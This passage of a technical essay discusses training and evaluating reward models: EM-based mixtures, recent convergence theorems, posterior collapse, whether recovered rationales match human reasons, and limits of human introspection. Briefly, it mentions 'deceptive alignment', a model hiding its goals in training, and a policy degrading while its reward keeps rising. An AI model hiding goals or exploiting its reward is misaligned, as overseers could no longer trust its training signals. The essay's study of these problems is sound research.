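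When the scores come from a neural network, the maximization in the M-step is a non-convex problem, so in practice the M-step is a few gradient steps on small batches of data. With the exact posterior, the gradient of the ELBO at the old parameters equals the gradient of the log-likelihood, so one small step on the full data improves the fit. A step on a batch improves the fit only on average and may worsen the fit on the rest of the data. EM with batch steps is a form of stochastic gradient ascent, with no stronger guarantee of finding the best fit.

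### Four recent theorems

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a deep reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a small network learns a feature. Bohne and colleagues give a convergence theorem for Mix-DPO. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) proves a result about EM when the hidden variable is written reasoning.

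| Theorem | Training data | What it guarantees | Does training find the best fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Preference pairs, one shared reward | Accuracy of the best-fitting network | Assumed |
| Higuchi and colleagues | Noisy numerical scores | Recovery of one hidden direction, then accuracy of the fitted reward | Not assumed; proved in two stages for a special model |
| Bohne and colleagues | Preference pairs, several hidden groups | Approach to a stationary point | Neither assumed nor proved |
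| Xu | Sampled reasoning with known rewards | Expected reward never falls | Neither assumed nor proved; exact E-step assumed |

Luo and colleagues estimate the reward from preference pairs with a deep network, defined as the one with the highest likelihood among all networks of a given size. They state that optimisation is outside their scope. They assume that the true reward is bounded and smooth, that its values over the possible responses to each prompt sum to zero, and that the data contain enough comparisons to link all the responses. They also assume that everyone shares one reward, so nothing about the judge is hidden.

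Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared error then shrinks as N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness. With β = 1, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons for ten inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many for 100. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so the bound has no practical use for language models.

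The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They used networks with 3 to 13 layers, trained on 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten inputs, and a broad range of sizes worked nearly as well as the best. For the same problem with β = 1, the theorem prescribes a network about 45,600 units wide and 43,000 layers deep.

Higuchi and colleagues analyse the training process when the inputs are normally distributed and the true reward is an unknown polynomial, bounded above, of the input's projection onto one hidden direction. With many dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the hidden one, so the network starts with very little signal. They prove that stochastic gradient descent nevertheless aligns a constant fraction of the network's neurons with the hidden direction, with high probability. The number of samples needed for the initial alignment grows roughly in proportion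 to the dimension in the easiest cases and as a higher power of it in harder ones.

The network's output weights stay fixed while the directions are learned. Training then freezes the directions and fits the output weights by ridge regression, which is convex. The proof depends on this separation. In one version, a preliminary reward model determines how much each sample counts. Higuchi and colleagues freeze this model because they consider letting it change along with the fitted reward "highly nonconvex and theoretically intractable".

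This is progress on question 3, but the network learns from numerical scores rather than choices between pairs. The hidden direction is also a property of the reward and is the same for every judge, so recovering it gives no information about why a particular judge made a particular choice.

**Mixtures.** Bohne and colleagues prove that the gradient of the ELBO tends to zero and that the responsibilities and parameters converge, so training approaches a stationary point. They assume that the ELBO is smooth, finite and coercive (it falls without limit as the parameters grow), that the gradient estimates are unbiased with limited noise, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

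However, coercivity fails for the heads in their main experiments. Each head is a final linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns the layer's outputs into token probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of this layer shifts all the outputs by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the parameters can grow without limit while the ELBO stays the same. A penalty on the size of the weights would fix this. The proof also assumes the ELBO rises at every step, but noisy M-steps raise it only on average. Even if the gradient tends to zero, the parameters need not converge to a single point.

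The claim about the gradient is still plausible, since similar results hold for stochastic gradient methods in general. But it is weak, because heads that start identical can satisfy it without learning anything about the hidden groups.

Bohne and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a variant that replaces the E-step with random soft assignments, whose sharpness depends on a temperature. This variant approaches a stationary point of a smoothed objective, which matches the original only as the temperature goes to zero. The smoothness assumption fails in that limit.

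**EM over reasoning.** In Xu's setup, a model writes reasoning and an answer, and a known function gives the output a positive reward. The ideal E-step reweights all possible outputs in proportion to their rewards. If the M-step then doesn't lower the ELBO, the expected reward can't fall, by the same argument as for ordinary EM. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the expected reward rises, since an algorithm that left the model unchanged would also satisfy it.

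A developer could apply the theorem to preference data by setting the reward to the probability of the recorded label given the reasoning. Even the ideal algorithm would then optimize the average probability of the labels across the dataset, whereas maximum likelihood uses the average log-probability.

Xu points out that the practical algorithm approximates both steps. It samples a few outputs per question, rescales their rewards within each batch and subtracts the average. Outputs with below-average rewards get negative weights, which no probability distribution can have, so the update isn't an M-step for any q. The theorem doesn't explain why the algorithm, used with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, still scored 88.8% on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, compared with 86.7% for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

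### When the best fit ignores the hidden variable

Even a perfect optimiser can produce a useless model, because the global minimum of the training objective may be useless. In the two-parameter example with a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) added to the loss, the smallest possible penalty for a given product uv is λ|uv|. Near the origin, increasing uv lowers the original loss at a rate of 0.25, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.25. At λ = 0.25 or above, the origin becomes the global minimum instead of a saddle, and the model predicts 50% even though the judge has a clear preference.

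Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, proved that the ELBO can have the same effect. They studied a model in which a linear encoder produces the hidden variable and a linear decoder predicts the target from it. If the encoder's noise is fixed, training is equivalent to factorising a matrix with penalties on both factors. If that noise also matches the prior's, a dimension of the hidden variable avoids collapse only if the corresponding signal in the data is stronger than √β times the decoder's noise level, where β is the weight on the KL term. If no signal is strong enough, the global minimum is complete posterior collapse.

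In this linear model, a small enough β always prevents collapse. In Kim and Kim's experiments, however, VPL collapsed on one dataset at the smallest β and recovered at a larger one. The optimisation, rather than the objective, may have caused that collapse. Developers need to know which is responsible, because restarting can help a run that is stuck but can't help when the objective favours collapse.

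### Restarts, warm starts and convex substitutes

The simplest remedy is to train from several random starting points and keep the run with the highest likelihood. This works well against saddles and identical components, but the number of runs needed to avoid poor local maxima rises quickly with the number of groups. Under the simplified calculation above, a 95% chance of at least one good start takes 12 runs for three clusters and more than 8,000 for ten. Each run of a large reward model takes a lot of compute, and there is no proof that even the best of several runs is the global optimum. Disagreement between runs is still informative, because if two runs reach the same loss with different hidden groups, the developer should trust neither set.

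A warm start puts the algorithm near a good solution. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite work on mixtures of regressions that gets a rough estimate from the data's moments (averages of products of the variables) and then refines it with EM. For reward models, the components must start out different because EM can't separate identical ones. Copying one Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone into each component, the obvious warm start, therefore doesn't work. It would be better to sort judges into rough groups by their choices first or, as Bohne and colleagues suggest, to start each component from a model trained for a different criterion. A start of this kind also influences which solution EM finds. If one head begins as a model of politeness and remains one, that is only weak evidence that any judge cared about politeness.

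If the features are frozen and only a linear head is trained, the training problem for an ordinary reward model is convex again. The guarantees of Nika and colleagues then apply, with the error of 2ε when the frozen features can't express the true reward. For a mixture, the problem remains non-convex even with frozen features, and the linear heads can still start out identical.

The factorised model has a convex substitute. The developer learns a single matrix with one column Vw for each judge, rather than learning the shared features V and each judge's weights w separately. The score gaps are linear in this matrix, so the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in it. A penalty on the sum of the matrix's singular values (the nuclear norm) keeps the number of effective features small. In the two-parameter example, the developer learns the product uv directly, with a penalty of λ|uv|.

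The substitute removes the saddle but needs more memory. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 1,500 judges, the matrix has about 6.1 million entries, compared with about 45,000 numbers for a model with eight features. It also returns only the products of features and weights, so the features and weights themselves remain as ambiguous as before. When the hidden variable is written reasoning, there is no such matrix to learn.

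### Why a low loss is not enough

Large networks often train well despite all this. Random starts almost always avoid strict saddles, and Luo and colleagues cite separate work that proves convergence for networks with far more parameters than the data require. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) describes good local optima as usually acceptable in practice. I think this is reasonable for a developer who only wants to predict preferences, because held-out accuracy directly measures whether the model predicts well, and it matters little whether a slightly better optimum exists.

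The argument doesn't extend to the hidden part, because models with different hidden variables can give the labels the same probabilities and so have the same loss. A larger network may make a good fit easier to find, but it can worsen this problem because it also makes it easier to predict the labels while ignoring the hidden variable.

A standard test can miss the failure in which a mixture's components are identical. The true groups, with rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and the failed mixture, with both rates at 0.55, each predict that a new judge picks the more accurate response 55% of the time. If the test set has one label per judge, both have a loss of 0.688. With two labels per judge, the loss for the pair of labels is 1.249 for the true groups and 1.376 for the failed mixture, so the developer can tell them apart, but only if each judge uses the same criterion for both labels.

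## Testing whether the recovered reasoning is the reasoning people used

Accurate predictions of new choices cannot show that a model has recovered the reasoning people used, because two people can reason differently and still choose the same way. Suppose every response is either correct or incorrect, and either polite or rude. One judge compares correctness first and considers politeness only to break a tie. Another gives 2 points for correctness and 1 for politeness, then picks the response with the higher total. Both judges rank the four kinds of response in the same order, so they agree on every pair. Even unlimited labels therefore couldn't show which process a judge used.

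The two judges choose differently only when the responses change. If politeness can range from 0 to 3, the second judge gives 3 points to an incorrect response with full marks for politeness and 2 to a correct, rude one, and so prefers the incorrect response. The first judge still picks the correct one. This matters for reward models because reinforcement learning can push a language model towards kinds of responses that were rare in the preference data.

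### A two-stage model of kidney allocation

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to recover how people decide as well as what they choose. They studied people deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. In interviews for an earlier study, some people had described shortcuts, such as asking only whether a patient had any dependents, or counting the features in each patient's favour.

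The model has two stages. In the first, a learned "editing rule" h_i turns a patient's value on feature i into a contribution to that patient's score. The rule might be a threshold, a curve that flattens out, or zero everywhere if the judge ignores the feature. In the second stage, a fixed rule adds up the contributions and compares the totals:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ_i [h_i(a_i) − h_i(b_i)]),

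where a_i and b_i are the two patients' values. With the logistic σ, this is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about choice probabilities:

- Complementarity: the order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
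- Weak transitivity: the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
- Codomain span: for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible opponent whom that patient would beat with that probability.
- Noninteractive compositionality: the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: the previous axiom holds once certain context features are fixed, so the number of dependents, say, can affect how a judge treats the other features.

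The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score and that σ is a smooth S-shaped function. Adding the fourth splits the score into one curve per feature. Replacing the fourth with the fifth allows a different set of curves for each value of the context features.

A good fit to this form is weak evidence of how a judge reached a decision. Cousins and colleagues prove that if the possible options can be listed, complementarity is the only axiom needed to write a choice rule as a function of the difference between two scores. The proof gives each option a different power of 2 as its score, so the difference identifies the pair. The other axioms rule out some patterns of choice, but they don't identify the steps that led to a choice. The tie-breaking judge and the point-adding judge fit the two-stage form equally well, with the same curves.

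### Simulated judges and real participants

Cousins and colleagues tested the method against known rules by simulating five decision-makers, DM1 to DM5, who each made 1,000 comparisons. DM1 gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. DM1 then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks the patient who comes out ahead.

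The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. Its curve for dependents rises between none and one, and its curve for waiting time rises after six years. Logistic regression can only fit straight lines to these features, and the decision tree didn't show the thresholds clearly. The two-stage model's accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.68 for the tree. But its lead over logistic regression is no larger than each model's typical variation between repeated splits of the data, which was also 0.02.

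The noise in DM1's choices helps explain why such different models score so similarly. Suppose half of the patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years, and no two would gain the same number of years. Even someone who knew DM1's rule exactly would then predict only about 80% of the choices. The evidence that the model found the right rule comes from comparing its curves with the rule, which the researchers could do only because they wrote the rule themselves.

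DM5 picks the patient favoured by more features. It was the only simulated judge on which the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and a neural network. Counting features can produce cycles, which no total score can reproduce. If three patients have the values (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three features, the first beats the second on two features, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. The axioms therefore exclude a process that some people say they use. DM1's rule for years of life causes a milder version of the problem because it awards one point however large the difference is, which the model can only approximate.

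Nobody knows the true rule behind real people's choices. In Study One, 15 participants made an average of about 383 usable choices each, and the two-stage model and logistic regression both averaged 90% accuracy. In Study Two, with 40 participants, the two-stage model averaged 90% and logistic regression 89%.

Cousins and colleagues examine one participant, P4, whose choices the two-stage model predicted with 78% accuracy and logistic regression with 76%. According to the learned curves, P4 mostly ignored past crimes, cared about extra years of life only for patients without dependents, and gave much more weight to the first dependent than to the second. Cousins and colleagues interpret the weighting of dependents as roughly a threshold. But patients had only 0, 1 or 2 dependents, so a judge who gives each further dependent a little less weight could produce the same pattern. Nobody compared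 the curves with P4's own account. Cousins and colleagues also say that their axioms describe the process a person would ideally follow, which may differ from the process that person actually follows.

Accuracy can be more informative if researchers choose the test pairs well. Each participant in Study One had about 115 test choices. If two fitted models disagree on 5% of them, only about six choices help decide between the models. Researchers would do better to give the participant 60 new pairs on which the models disagree. Exactly one model is right about each pair, and if both were equally likely to be right, a split of 40 to 20 or wider would occur only about 1% of the time.

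### Comparing written rationales with human reasons

When the hidden variable is text, researchers can compare a model's rationale with reasons that people wrote. Most of this work uses HelpSteer3, which also supplied GRAM-R²'s human-written explanations. Three to five annotators chose a response in each pair and justified the choice in one or two sentences (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The annotators' choices agree closely, partly because the dataset keeps only the three most similar judgements of each pair and excludes pairs where even those three differ widely. People who agree on a choice may still have different reasons for it.

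Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used these justifications to define a measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 split each human justification into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept only examples with three to seven reasons. The model under test then listed its own top five reasons. Another language model matched the two lists one to one, so that one broad remark couldn't count several times, and scored each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total match score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over examples.

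One prompt asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called "Tips". Annotators preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that response A left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also picked B. o3 counted characters, identified the missing name and matched three of the annotators' four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them, and instead cited B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths.

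The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second person would score. Suppose a comparison has ten sound reasons and the first judge mentions three. A second judge who picks five of the ten at random would, on average, match half of the first judge's reasons and score 0.5. A low score can therefore mean that the model gave other reasons, which may be just as valid.

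A related measure is how often a model makes the right choice for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the main arguments in models' critiques with those in human critiques. When a model picked the right response, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, which fits the earlier point that a label with only two possible values does little to filter out bad reasoning.

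They checked their matching method against their own annotations of 49 critiques, and it was correct on 45. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. Matching errors also inflate low rates. If the method is wrong 8% of the time in both directions, a true rate of about 22% would appear as 26%.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call the same quantity spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, they report a rate of 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half the rate Wang, Wang and colleagues found for the same model on data from the same source. The rate depends on the references and matching rules, which differed between the two studies. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments into a reference rationale and then judge whether each model's rationale agreed with it. Gemini 3 Pro itself had the lowest rate, 5.6%, which may partly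 reflect agreement with its own writing. Their other two benchmarks have no human reasons, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references after seeing the labels, and those results compare each model's reasoning with Gemini 3 Pro's.

Another risk of using language models as matchers is that they may agree with each other but not with people. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* only partly addresses this by showing that two different matchers gave almost identical scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared models with human annotators on explanations of European Court of Human Rights cases. When rating how comprehensive an explanation was, three language models had an agreement score of 0.41 among themselves (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.09 among the human annotators. The models' ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. But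 on the simpler question of whether something occurred, the models matched 96–98% of the human labels. Checking whether a particular reason appears in a list is closer to this simpler question, so matching is probably more trustworthy than asking a model how good a rationale is.

### What training on labels does to the reasons

Several groups measured how these scores change during training. In the next table, better results have a higher share of matched reasons and a lower share of right choices with wrong reasons.

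| Measure | Before training | Trained on labels only | Trained on labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, HelpSteer3 (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Right choices with wrong reasons, 8B model (Lai and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Right choices with wrong reasons, 14B model (Lai and colleagues) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |

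Training on labels alone made the reasons worse in three of the four cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They call the problem deceptive alignment, which usually means that a model hides its goals during training. Their evidence supports the simpler explanation that vague reasons earn the same reward as careful ones and take less work.

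Rewarding both the reasons and the labels also improved accuracy. For the larger of Wang, Liu and colleagues' two models, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. Human reasons evidently contain useful information that the labels lack.

Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to get more out of a small number. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 had a human critique and the rest had only a label. One model learns from the critiques to list the points that a sound evaluation of a given pair should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

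2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when its choice is right.

A model's accuracy can reveal little about its reasons. In one of their ablations, removing the bonus from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model lowered its accuracy on HelpSteer3 by only 1 point, from 77.7% to 76.7%, but raised the share of its correct choices that came with an unreliable critique from 17% to 26%.

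Wrong reasons may also do harm when the reward model is used to train a language model. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with almost equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B (74.1%) and RRM-32B (74.7%). The rate of spurious correctness was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B. A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

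They then correlated the trained language models' performance with the reward models' accuracy and with the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the reasons were right. Across three benchmarks, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter measure. Most of this contrast comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Among the six other reward models whose results they list, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but accuracy predicts performance much better than it appears to when RRM-32B is included.

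A rationale can match what people would generally say about a pair without matching the labeller's own reasons. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to imitate individual annotators' explanations. A language model then tried to pick out the intended annotator from four people's explanations of the same item. On one dataset it did only moderately better than chance, because the four often discussed the same evidence. On another, annotators' habits of scoring and explaining were easier to recognise.

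### Recording reasons when people choose

Researchers can avoid some guesswork by asking for reasons when they collect the labels. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) did this in *PREDILECT* for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without disturbing the people around it. Twenty participants each watched 20 pairs of video clips, picked the better clip in each pair and could then write a reason for their choice. They gave a reason for 61% of the preferences they expressed, about 210 reasons in total.

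GPT-4 turned each remark into features from a short list (distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed) and noted whether the robot had done well and whether the value was high or low. The system then found the part of the clip where that feature was highest or lowest and raised or lowered the reward there, which turned a preference for a whole clip into information about particular moments in it. The robot's reward levelled off just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for a robot trained only on preferences from another 20 participants.

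Translating the remarks introduced errors of its own. GPT-4 identified the features correctly 86% of the time, judged against a human's reading, and about 12% of the features it reported were ones the participant hadn't mentioned. The translation would also have missed any reason outside the three listed features.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the translation step by having people tick reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". In this study, people compared the paths of a simulated off-road robot in 350 pairs. A small network reads features of each path and has two outputs, a reward and a predicted probability for each reason. Its training loss is

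preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × regularisation.

The preference loss is the standard Bradley–Terry loss, and the regularisation discourages rewards that are large or change abruptly over time. The researchers trained the robot on a mixture of its ordinary task reward and the learned human reward. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which version had produced them. The two figures in each cell are for human-reward weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

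| Reward model trained on | Robot reached the goal safely | Annotators' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons helped a lot compared with using preferences alone. But regularisation, which requires no extra work from annotators, did at least as well as reasons on both measures. With regularisation, adding reasons made almost no difference on annotators' preferences and had mixed effects on safety. The reasons may simply have stabilised a network trained on very little data.

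The design also doesn't force the reward to depend on the reasons. Both outputs use the same internal features, but the network could correctly predict that people will tick "safe clearance" while its reward depends mostly on path length. Making the reward a function of the predicted reasons would fix this, but the reward would then ignore anything missing from the list.

### How well people know their own reasons

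All these comparisons assume that people report their reasons accurately. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements and instead infer a plausible cause. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

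Nisbett and Wilson also found that outside observers often gave the same explanations as the participants, which suggests that both groups relied on shared ideas about why people make choices. A language model learns those ideas from human writing. Its rationale could therefore match a judge's stated reason perfectly even when the real cause was something else, such as a preference for longer answers that the judge hadn't noticed.

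In an experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had.

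Critics questioned how much these results show. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that many of the original experiments compared groups, and that an individual cannot observe a difference between groups. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed at least as good as the last. Position would then have affected the choice only through these comparisons, and a shopper who cited quality would have been describing the comparison honestly. Failing to notice a swap in a choice blindness experiment may show poor memory for the choice more than ignorance of the reasons for it.

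The accuracy of people's explanations also depends on how they are asked. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report thoughts they are attending to at the time, whereas asking a general "why" question later encourages guessing. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

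Judges of AI responses can probably report their reasons more accurately than the shoppers could when the reason is something they can point to, such as a wrong date or a missing product name. They are probably less accurate when the cause is tone, length or the order of presentation. Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that people who analysed their reasons for liking different jams agreed less with expert ratings. Wang, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that having to give reasons makes annotators more careful. In either case, reasons collected this way may not describe the thinking of judges who only click a button.

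### Checks in order of strength

The checks below are ordered from the weakest evidence about human reasoning to the strongest. The first four need only people's choices and a trained model, though some of those choices may have to be newly collected.

1. Test the model on pairs where rival explanations predict different choices. This can show that one explanation predicts better than another, but it can't rule out explanations that nobody has tried.

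2. Apply the method to simulated judges with known rules, like DM1, or add a known preference to real data. If the method fails, its results for real people deserve little trust. If it succeeds, it can find rules of that kind, but real people may use others. The simulations should include rules that break the model's assumptions, as DM5 does.

3. Change the recovered reasoning and see whether the prediction changes, for example by replacing a judge's code with noise or a rationale with one from an unrelated pair. (The swap test and PARROT's consistency check are weaker substitutes.) This can show that the model relies on its hidden variable, but not that the judge relied on the same thing.

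4. Split a judge's labels in half, fit the model to each half and compare the results. If the two halves give different rules, neither is a reliable description of the judge. Agreement shows that the rule is stable, but a method with a built-in bias will find the same wrong rule twice.

5. Compare the recovered reasons with reasons the judge gave at the time of the choice. The score needs two reference points, namely how well another person who made the same choice matches the judge, and how well the model's reasons match that other person. If the model matches the judge no better than it matches the other person, it has recovered common reasons for the choice and nothing specific to the judge. A good match is still only as accurate as the judge's own account.

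6. Edit the responses and collect new choices. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A, and the recovered reason is a factual error in B. Correct the error, keep B's length and style the same, and show the pair to 100 new judges. If the error was the main reason, A's share should fall towards 50%. If judges were really responding to A's greater length, it should stay near 80%. This tests the cause directly and doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own thinking. However, it is hard to change one quality of a text without affecting others, and the result describes judges as a group. The reason behind one particular past label remains uncertain, because nobody can run that judgement again.
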